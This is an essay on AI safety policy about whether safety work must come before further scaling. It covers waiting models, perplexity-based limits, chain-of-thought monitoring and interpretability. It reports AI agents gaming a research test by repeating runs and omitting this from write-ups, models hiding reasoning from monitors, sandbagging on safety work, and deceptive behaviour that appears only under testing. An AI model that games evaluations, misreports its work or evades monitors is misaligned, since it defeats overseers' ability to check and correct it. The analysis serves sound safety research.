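The sixth premise, that waiting prevents more loss than it causes, is easiest to examine with numbers. Suppose Y yields 1 unit of benefit a year, and a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. The chance that Y causes the catastrophe is 10% without X and 2% with X, and X takes three years to complete.

Suppose X takes three years, each year of waiting loses 1 unit of value, and X lowers the chance of a 100-unit loss from 10% to 2%. Waiting loses 3 units but reduces the expected loss by 8, for a net gain of 5. Waiting would only break even if X took eight years, or if it took three years but lowered the chance only to 7%.

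In general, a wait of T years is worthwhile when

b × T < (p − q) × C

where b is the yearly benefit of Y, p and q are the chances of catastrophe without and with X, and C is the cost of the catastrophe. If waiting also prolongs a state risk that Y would have ended, the expected yearly loss from that risk has to be added to b. The table shows how much the answer depends on each assumption.

| Change to the example | Saving from X | Cost of each year's wait | Break-even wait |
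|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 | 8 years |
| X lowers the chance only to 7% | 3 | 1 | 3 years |
| Each year of waiting carries a 1% risk of an equally bad catastrophe, which Y would end | 8 | 2 | about 4 years |
| The catastrophe costs 1,000 units | 80 | 1 | 80 years |

X might also not be ready in time. If developers would go ahead after three years regardless, waiting is still worthwhile as long as X has more than a three-in-eight chance of being ready by then.

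People disagree most about p. Dean Ball's estimate is 0.01%, so even an X that removed the risk completely would save only 0.01 units, or less than four days of benefits. Max Tegmark's is 90%, which would make an X that lowered the risk to 2% worth waiting 88 years for. Estimating the other numbers more carefully won't resolve a disagreement this large.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom's 2026 paper makes the strongest case that waiting for safer superintelligence does serious harm. He considers only the interests of people alive now (a person-affecting view). About 170,000 people die every day, and most of those now living will die within a few decades. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

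His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would live for about 1,400 more years. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The inequality holds for any x below about 97%.

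The second model allows for waiting. Safety work reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year, but about 2.5% of people die each year before they can benefit. It is best to launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula gives about 19%. A world that started at 20% should therefore wait about eight months, and a world that started at 50% should wait about nine years. Both should then accept nearly a one-in-five chance of extinction.

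The longest waits come when the initial risk is high and safety progress is slow but still worth having. If the risk falls very quickly, the work is soon done, and if it falls very slowly, waiting achieves so little that people may as well launch superintelligence while they are alive to benefit. Bostrom also tries versions in which people dislike gambling with their lives, which lengthens the wait, and versions in which life after superintelligence is much better, which shortens it. In most cases the best delay is still no more than a few years.

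The timing of the delay matters as well. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of general intelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the real system and use its help. In many of his scenarios it is best to reach that point sooner than the world otherwise would and then pause for some months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is still a sequencing claim, but only wide deployment and the last stage of scaling have to wait. Developers would not delay reaching general intelligence, which Bostrom sees as partly a means of getting the safety work done.

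He does not present this as a policy recommendation, and he lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. People might pause too early, see no benefit, and refuse to pause again when it would help. A temporary halt might also become permanent, because those in charge could always find a reason to wait a little longer.

Waiting also harms some people more than others. An 80-year-old loses far more from a ten-year delay than a child does, and someone who is very poor or in poor health has less to lose from a risky launch. Bostrom argues that the best launch date moves earlier if society gives extra weight to the worst off.

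The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that this is not how people value their lives (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*). He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom allows that people may misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström thinks overriding them on this would be unacceptably paternalistic. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

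Averaging across people creates another difficulty. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each. That averages 42 years per person, against 40 without the launch, so the launch is better under the first model. Hardly anyone would agree, which suggests that life expectancy leaves out much of what matters about survival.

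The model also makes waiting look worse by assuming that ordinary medicine will not greatly extend life. In one case Bostrom considers, people become confident that age-related decline is about to slow by 90%. Waiting 50 years would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Someone who wants a long delay therefore has a good reason to support research on ageing, including research that uses existing AI systems.

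Counting future generations changes the answer most. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best on that view if they lower the risk of extinction. Individual deaths during the delay are still losses, but they don't prevent later generations from existing, so the state risk that matters most is the chance that humanity goes extinct while it waits. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year, and safety work again reduces the risk from superintelligence by 10% a year. A world where the risk from superintelligence starts at 20% should then wait about 29 years, until that risk is below 1%, to give humanity the best chance of surviving, whereas on Bostrom's person-affecting view it should wait eight months.

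That long wait depends on the world being fairly safe in the meantime. If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes were 1% instead of 0.1%, the best wait would fall to about eight years. It also depends on safety work continuing to reduce the risk by a tenth every year for decades. If progress stopped after five years, there would be little reason to wait beyond that.

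## When the precondition depends on the thing it should precede

A strict order works only if people can reach X without doing Y. For example, nobody could follow a rule to learn to swim before getting in the water. Critics of "safety first" think AI has the same problem. If researchers can develop and test safety methods only on more capable models, they can't finish the safety work before somebody builds those models.

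Whether the objection applies depends on how a rule's threshold, y*, compares with c, the lowest level of capability at which researchers could complete X. If c is at or below y*, developers can obey the rule and eventually move past the threshold. If c is above y*, X is a circular precondition because completing it takes models that the rule forbids, so a limit meant to be temporary becomes permanent.

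The word "only" matters because stronger models may just make the work faster. In the earlier worked example, X was worth waiting at most eight years for. Suppose it would take 20 years with today's models but three with the next generation. Developers could obey a halt at today's level, but the wait would do more harm than good. A halt one generation later might be worthwhile, provided reaching that generation was not too dangerous.

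The objection also counts only against a limit at a particular level, so the swimming school can still keep beginners in the shallow end.

### The objection in 2023 and now

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made this objection in 2023, during the debate over a pause at the level of GPT-4. She argued that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so researchers have to watch a model misbehave, correct it and check the result. A pause would confine them to models that developers could already align fairly well. She pointed out that before 2020 safety researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on. They worked mostly on theory, and in her view little of it helped with later systems.

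Belrose also thought alignment and capability research were almost inseparable. If each generation of models was only slightly more capable than the last, developers could use well-tested models to help align their successors.

Developers did not pause, so researchers got the stronger models she wanted them to have. She was right that these models would reveal new problems. Agents can now run long experiments by themselves and then describe the results misleadingly, a failure that researchers could hardly have studied in GPT-4. But such failures count against her view that alignment was keeping up. The faster progress Amodei describes in 2026 also leaves less time to test each generation before the next one arrives.

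Her objection is weaker against a pause today if Amodei is right that present models are extremely useful for safety research.

### Research that takes calendar time

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that safety research's greatest need is better models. Nate Soares, its president, argues in *A note about differential technological development* that some of the work is serial, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before, however many people are working on it.

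Soares imagines that aligning a general AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People could do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year projects. The other 100 are four 25-year projects that extra staff would not shorten. If general AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is disastrous, even if it also completes all 900 parallel years, because the 25-year projects would no longer finish in time.

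Soares expects that many people could fairly easily share the work of observing how models behave. Finding the right concepts for understanding minds is more serial, and may require a new generation of researchers who grew up with better ideas. Powerful models would attract money and talent to alignment, but he expects only a handful of years to remain by then. He also finds that talented newcomers tend to start new lines of research instead of speeding up existing ones. More lines make it more likely that one succeeds, but each still takes as long.

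The numbers are only illustrative, and it is hard to know how much of the real work is serial until somebody has done it. A commenter replied to Soares that the most important period starts when people understand roughly how to build general AI and ends with strong superintelligence. If the systems people build stay close to the limit of what is possible, that period might be longer, because there would be less room for a sudden jump.

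Unlike extra staff, AI could also shorten serial work by thinking faster. If AI researchers completed each step ten times as fast as people do, a 25-year project would take two and a half years. Experiments would limit the gain. The research group Epoch AI notes in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress only if they can divide the work usefully, and that experiments contain steps that have to happen in sequence. The same limits slow capability research, which makes it easier for safety to keep up.

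A long pause may not be possible either. In his 2026 essay on restraint, Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. If that continued during a pause, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. These efficiency gains would probably slow during a pause, and Carlsmith thinks controls on chips could hold for at least a few years, but he doubts that a pause could last for decades. If he is right, people could not finish Soares's 25-year projects during a pause unless something made the research much faster.

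### Having AI do the safety work

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith hopes that AI itself will make the research faster. He describes two feedback loops, one of which is recursive self-improvement. In the other, people use models that are still safe to strengthen the three abilities he distinguishes, which then lets them use more capable models safely. The strategy works if safety improves as fast as capability, or if people can hold capability back until safety catches up.

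AI can help with all three. For safety progress, models already monitor other models' reasoning for signs of cheating and label parts of neural networks for interpretability researchers. For risk evaluation, models could run tests and make forecasts. Forecasting is promising because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. For capability restraint, models could help design chips that let inspectors monitor how a data centre uses them, or help find terms that rival countries would accept.

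Even if AI systems do all the alignment work, they will need time to do it. Carlsmith therefore wants restraint. He prefers a system in which developers need approval for each new level of capability, based on meeting a safety standard, and he thinks a single long pause is the wrong model. Regulators might adjust the standard if projects outside the system were catching up. The rules would also have to leave safety researchers enough computing power and access to suitable models, since a complete shutdown would stop their automated work too.

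This strategy is also circular, because people want AI's help to make AI safe but need AI to be fairly safe before they can rely on its help. Connor Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, call this an "ordering error" and say alignment has to come first.

Carlsmith takes the objection seriously and sees three ways the strategy could fail. Researchers may be unable to tell good safety work from bad. A power-seeking model may deliberately do worse on safety research while working normally on everything else. Any model capable enough to help much may also be capable of taking over. He still thinks it would be foolish to abandon such a powerful tool before seriously trying to use it.

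In 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed instead to make people smarter and let them solve alignment. This would avoid relying on AI, but Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade to produce results. Copying human brains into software could produce much faster researchers, but he expects that to take a long time without a great deal of AI labour, and using that labour would bring back the dependence on AI.

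### A changing safety tax

The safety tax is the extra work it takes to make a system safe as well as capable. This tax can change quickly for AI systems because AI may speed up safety research more than capabilities research, or the reverse.

Suppose every four units of capability work require one unit of safety work. A developer whose staff are equally productive at both must then put 20% of its effort into safety. If AI makes capability research ten times as productive but safety research only twice as productive, the necessary share rises to 56%. With the two speed-ups reversed, it falls to about 5%. In general, the share is

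A / (A + 4B)

where A is the factor by which AI speeds up capability research and B is the factor for safety research.

The tax may rise and then fall. Systems about as capable as people have few ways to take over the world, so a modest effort may be enough to keep them safe. Once the technology is mature, researchers may know which designs they can trust. The most dangerous period would then be in between, when systems are somewhat more capable than people. Capability research could race ahead in that period because it often has clear scores to optimise, such as speed or accuracy, which make it easier to automate.

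This is a conjecture, and the advantage of clear scores may fade as AI gets better at judging work without them. If the conjecture is right, developers need to agree to share the burden before the tax peaks. A company that moved more than half its effort into safety while its rivals did not would soon fall behind.

### The proposed stopping place

If people can hold AI back for only a limited time, Carlsmith suggests using much of that time in what he calls the "sweet spot". At that stage, models are capable enough to greatly improve the three abilities but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Bostrom's case for a late pause relies on a similar idea.

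Let u be the level at which models become that useful, and d the level at which they could take over despite the precautions. For the sweet spot to help, several things must be true:

- u must be lower than d. Anyone who thinks that a system able to solve alignment could also outwit its makers will doubt this.
- Developers must stay between u and d for long enough. If models would normally pass from one to the other in six months, halving the speed of development would give researchers a year.
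- Researchers must be able to get good safety work out of the models and recognise it.
- Developers must use the models heavily for safety, when they could be using them to build products or the next model.
- Somebody must be able to tell roughly where u and d are.

Better computer security widens the gap by raising d, because it makes taking over harder without making models less useful. Models may also become useful for some tasks before others. For example, they might help countries negotiate long before they can do alignment research.

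Carlsmith sees drawbacks in waiting for the sweet spot before slowing down. Earlier attempts to slow down might make later ones easier by giving governments practice and building the institutions they need. If a developer races to the sweet spot while promising to slow down there, others have good reason to doubt the promise. And models in the sweet spot could probably speed up capability research a great deal, so one careless developer could quickly move past the sweet spot.

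### How much research AI can do

The case for stopping soon is stronger if present models are already useful researchers. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

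Inventing a new method was much harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to devise a better way to train AI. Each model had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 35% of the human method's gain. Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for how much Sol's method slowed training and excluding gains from luck. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both identified in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out of its write-up.

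Newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored best by partly reproducing it, but fell short of the original. So the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

These results may soon be out of date. Writing for the evaluator METR in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure.

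Neither OpenAI's success rates nor Epoch's test shows how much AI speeds up safety research compared with capability research, which determines the safety tax. Epoch's task gave the models a score they could use to track their progress, which many safety questions lack. A researcher can't simply give a model a real chance to seize power to see whether it would behave well. The results also don't show whether a model would work as hard on limiting its successors as on improving them. The misleading write-ups are a bad sign, though, because safety researchers would have to check such work themselves, and human attention is their scarcest resource.

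Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a more direct test on safety research. Agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a small version of the problem people would face in supervising superintelligence. The researchers measured the gap between how well the weak supervisor did by itself and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of that gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of roughly $18,000.

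The agents designed every experiment themselves, so AI can clearly do some valuable safety research already. But people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers, and the resulting method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. This is evidence that AI can do safety research once people have turned it into a measurable problem, and making it measurable is often the hardest part.

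### Dividing the precondition

A rule can avoid the circularity by dividing X according to what each part requires. Some safety work needs no further scaling, some needs today's models, and some needs models that don't exist yet. A strict order makes sense for the first two kinds. Developers can do the third kind only as stronger models arrive, so the rule should require them to finish it at each capability level before moving to the next.

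It won't always be obvious whether a piece of work should come before or after new models. Soares's serial theory needs no new models, so a rule could require it first, but whoever wrote the rule would have to justify a wait of decades. Work on existing models may be useful for longer than it seems. In *AIs at the current capability level may be important*, Ryan Greenblatt points out that researchers may be unable to measure something directly on a more powerful model, and that they can learn from how a property changes as models improve. Developers also have an incentive to claim that difficult safety work must wait for the next model, so a regulator could ask them to show what they had tried with the current one and why it wasn't enough.

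One example is the rule that a model's weights must be secure before anyone trains a more capable model. The weights are the numerical settings that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards, and the maker can't take the copy back.

Much of this security needs no AI. A developer can restrict which employees have access to the weights, require two people to approve any copying, and hire outside experts to try to break in. It can also limit how much data leaves its computers. If the weights are a terabyte and only ten gigabytes a day can leave, a thief would need 100 days to copy them, which gives the developer time to notice. None of this gets easier after another round of scaling, so it should come first.

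Today's models can then search the developer's own software for flaws. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. People could not repair the flaws as fast as the model found them. The rule should therefore require developers to repair the serious flaws in their own systems before the next training run, since a long list of known but unrepaired flaws would mostly help a thief.

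The developer needs the new model to test whether the defences will hold against attackers who have an equally capable model, or against the new model itself if it tries to copy its weights elsewhere. The developer can train the model on computers cut off from the internet, then have it attack a replica of the security system set up to guard worthless files. Staff would start using the model widely only after it had failed to break in, and the developer would repeat the test at every later level.

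Training still has to come before that test, so for a while the developer relies on defences it has tested only against weaker attackers. Defences that easily withstood the last model will probably withstand a slightly better one, but may not withstand a much better one. If a developer can't make a convincing case that its defences will withstand the model it plans to train, it should train a less capable one first.

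## Interpretability before scaling

A rule about securing a model's weights can be fairly precise because people know a lot about how thieves break into computers. A precise rule is harder to write for a danger inside the model, such as a tendency to deceive its developers whenever it could do so without being caught. Many safety researchers think developers should be able to see what a model is doing before they build a much stronger one.

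Researchers examine a model mainly by studying the numbers inside it, which is called interpretability, or by reading what it writes. Many recent models work through a problem in words before they answer, and a person or another model can check this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of trouble.

### A race with a target date

Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that interpretability is in a race with model intelligence. He expected AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027, and thought it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. He considered behavioural tests unreliable for detecting deceit, much like identifying terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

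A single artificial neuron usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, which makes it almost impossible to interpret alone. Anthropic and others had recently found a way to pick out combinations of neurons, called features, that each match one concept, such as music that expresses discontent. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. But it believed even a small model might contain a billion or more, so it had probably found 3% of them at most.

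Researchers could also trace how some features activate others. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates the one for Texas, which leads the model to answer Austin. In another experiment, one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's own forecast was slower. He bet strongly that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). With 2027 a few weeks away, Anthropic's goal looks unmet. In November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI was still asking for better ways to understand and monitor AI, and in December, Kaplan cited uncertainty about alignment as a reason to keep people overseeing AI that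 improves itself.

Amodei never made interpretability a strict precondition. He wrote that success was not all or nothing, because every advance lets people find more faults. He opposed a law requiring companies to use interpretability to inspect their models, since nobody could yet say what it should require. He preferred more research, public disclosure of safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China. The controls might give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability. At the time he doubted that even companies within democracies could slow down together, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe, but seventeen months later he asked them to do it.

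### Pachocki's common limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki proposes something closer to a rule. He argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from training it to predict a very large body of text, so developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict.

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is zero if the model was certain and right, and about 0.69 if it gave the right token a 50% chance. The average over a long text of N tokens is the log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss:

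log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Lower log-perplexity is better. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, and it is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A log-perplexity of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, like guessing a coin toss.

OpenAI had not published these scores before. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists most of the figures below. The GPT-4.5 figure comes from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's reply. The last column converts each score into the probability the model typically assigned to the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

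| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Small differences on this scale can matter a lot. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports Pachocki's claim that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear below 0.8. The gap between 0.76 and the top of the next window is smaller than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

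Progress along the scale has been uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and that scores improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onward. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's measurement method produced some of this pattern. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI admits that it had little text that the models had not seen in training.

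Pachocki's argument for a limit then goes as follows:

1. New and surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity gives some warning of them.
2. Models that score between 0.68 and 0.70 will probably have further transformative abilities. He doesn't know which, and developers may not be testing for them.
3. The main methods of checking a model's alignment will work less well on these models, which will also be better at noticing when someone is testing them.
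4. Developers should therefore agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read chains of thought.
5. They would then agree on the next limit.

He thinks another burst of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, which would leave little time to agree on the first one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, support the idea of agreed limits with safeguards before each step up.

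The proposal gives a range where Pachocki expects new abilities but does not set the first limit there or anywhere else. It also doesn't specify the other measurements, who would judge the milestone, what happens if nobody reaches it, or how good a successor to today's monitors would have to be.

### Whether perplexity can hold capability back

David Manheim objected to the proposal because OpenAI and Anthropic divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the next word a one-in-four chance. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss is 1.39. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a one-in-two chance, its average loss is 0.69. The second seems far better, even though the two predict equally well. Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so comparing average loss per token would put its models much closer to any limit than OpenAI's.

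Three OpenAI employees replied that the company was not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. Manheim thought that a good-faith attempt at a common rule should not leave competitors to explain why it needs adjusting. The employees are probably right about the arithmetic, since developers can measure loss per character instead of per token, but that doesn't make the published curves comparable. Kaplan told oaoage that each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare only how steeply the curves fall. A common limit would require somebody to run the same code on every company's models, using text that none of the models had trained on.

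Kaplan also gives figures for his more serious objection, that loss doesn't measure what models learn through reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 12 points worse.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would get around a limit on perplexity. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, before their later training, then estimated how fast a similar capability index rose among models with the same loss. It rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight reasoning models overall. A limit on perplexity could therefore slow progress by about half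 at most, with an uncertainty range of roughly a quarter to two-thirds.

If Ivanov's figures apply to the leading companies, three years under a fixed limit would still allow about 21 points of progress, as much as the best open models now make in about 19 months. He is unsure that they do, especially since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Kaplan expects that shift and thinks it could make development more dangerous. So a perplexity limit is useful for slowing progress, but it can't hold capability fixed while researchers finish the work that must come first.

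Developers could also manipulate a model's perplexity. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, so it would stay within any limit, however capable it was. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, expects that developers could easily worsen a model's perplexity while barely affecting the abilities they care about. Manheim agrees that they could do this deliberately, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to manipulate.

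Stein-Perlman would rather limit computing power, or make companies wait before using new models, than limit the models themselves. He argues that under such a limit, researchers would keep finding better methods. If China stole those methods, the limit would probably end suddenly, with all the accumulated progress available at once.

Even so, limiting perplexity has an advantage over limiting computing power alone, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around. Pachocki wants other measurements alongside it, so his position is close to that of Kaplan, who suggests combining measures of overall capability, of the ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring the ability to evade monitoring would track the danger that Pachocki's milestone is meant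 to address.

### A safeguard that scaling weakens

Monitoring chains of thought is attractive because anyone who can read can do it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, July 2025), written by researchers from several organisations, recommends it as one safeguard among others. The paper warns that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile, and asks developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, published a few months earlier, had found that a chain of thought can leave out what led a model to its answer.

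Monitoring works best if a model needs to write down its reasoning to do anything difficult and can't easily choose what the writing reveals. The second condition seemed to hold in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control their written reasoning.

Further scaling is likely to weaken both conditions. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes experiments on the effects of different kinds of training. Models with lower perplexity, and some with new designs, could do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, and training on text from other models, could make models better at controlling what they wrote. The paper calls these imperfect indicators, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor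 as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at working without written reasoning.

These findings support Pachocki's order better than a general worry about ignorance does. If every improvement in pretraining makes models harder to monitor, developers who don't start on a replacement until the old monitor fails will be unable to check their models while they build it. But the findings also support Kaplan, because a limit on perplexity alone would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which can weaken monitoring in the other way.

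Developers could also damage the safeguard by accident. Suppose a company wants to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but mistakenly applies the penalty to what the model writes in its reasoning. The model might then learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts without taking any fewer, and anyone who judged the training by reading the chains of thought would mistakenly see a large improvement. This is a reason for developers not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

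Amodei warned in 2025 of the same danger for interpretability, which he compared to an exam that students have not seen. If developers train a model until its internal features look harmless, they may teach it to look harmless without changing what it does. Even repeatedly adjusting the training in response to interpretability results would gradually make those results less reliable as an independent check.

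Some of the damage may be repairable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought gives more information about its eventual output. This stage doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't directly teach the model to satisfy one. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor, and all three became easier to monitor. However, the researchers already knew about the faults they were repairing, and a more capable model might still do something harmful without needing to reason about it in writing.

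### Whether seeing inside is necessary or enough

People often rely on things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see what it did to patients. Developers could similarly rely on how a model behaves in tests and on safeguards that limit the harm it can do. This may be enough for a model that isn't capable of doing much damage.

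The comparison with medicine fails if the model can tell that it is being tested. A drug works the same way in a trial as at home, but a deceptive model might behave well only during the test. Pachocki expects models to get better at telling tests from real use. Evidence that a model can't easily fake then becomes much more valuable, though it doesn't have to come from interpretability. For instance, monitors can watch what agents do, and investigators can search for hidden behaviour in ways the model doesn't expect.

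Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in May 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Researchers' tools capture only part of what happens inside a model, and failing to find deception doesn't show that none is there. He doesn't expect other methods to be highly reliable either, so he recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

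An imperfect check can still be very useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is deceptive, and a check catches 90% of deceptive models while wrongly flagging 5% of honest ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to about 1.2%. If it also passes a second, equally good check that fails for unrelated reasons, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if both checks miss the same models, the second one adds almost nothing. Interpretability could therefore be worth having even if it is no more accurate than behavioural tests, as long as it makes different mistakes.

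Nobody can measure the 90% directly, because nobody has a collection of powerful models known to be deceptive. Researchers have to plant faults in models and see whether the check finds them, as Anthropic's teams did. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that develops by itself.

Detecting a problem also doesn't make a model safe. Amodei compares interpretability to a brain scan, which a doctor uses to choose a treatment and then check whether it worked. A company that finds signs of deception still has to correct the problem or decide not to use the model.

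### From a general demand to a named test

"Understand models before scaling" is too demanding if it means explaining everything a model does, since some models may be safe enough without a full explanation. If it means understanding them somewhat better, developers have already complied. Amodei's reason for opposing a law in 2025 still applies to this weaker requirement, because the requirement doesn't tell companies what to do.

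It is much easier to defend a claim that a specific method must pass a specific test before a specific step is taken. Pachocki has proposed the outline of such a claim. To complete it, developers might agree on limits for both loss and overall capability, so that they couldn't simply shift their effort to reinforcement learning. They would not train a model expected to exceed either limit until a new monitor passed the following test.

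Outside evaluators would take the most capable existing model and prepare 1,000 tasks, with hidden sabotage in 200 of them. The model would discuss the sabotage openly in its written reasoning in 100 of those cases, and would have been trained to leave it out in the other 100. The monitor would have to catch at least 95 cases in each group while wrongly flagging no more than 40 of the remaining 800 tasks. Developers could not see the tasks beforehand or train the model against the monitor. The evaluators Anthropic plans to place inside the company could run a test like this.

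These numbers are only an example, and the right ones depend on how much harm a missed case could do. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to go on. This test would not fully resolve his doubt, because a monitor that works on today's best model may fail on the next. So the limits would have to allow only a modest increase in capability before developers repeated the test on the new model. If no monitor passed, developers would have to stay within the limits, but they would at least know which kinds of sabotage the monitors had missed.

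## Evaluations and safety cases before scaling

Since 2023, Anthropic has been trying out a rule for scaling that it calls an if-then commitment. A developer tests each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. If the model has one, the developer delays further training or release until stated safeguards exist.

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can agree in advance on what to do when it does. A city makes the same kind of rule when it requires sprinklers in every building over ten storeys. The rule costs the builder of a bungalow nothing, and someone who doubts that anyone will ever build a tower there can still vote for it. But the city needs a way to measure buildings and check sprinklers, and AI developers have trouble both measuring how dangerous a model is and checking that its safeguards work.

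### Anthropic's promise and its revisions

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to say what models several generations away would need.

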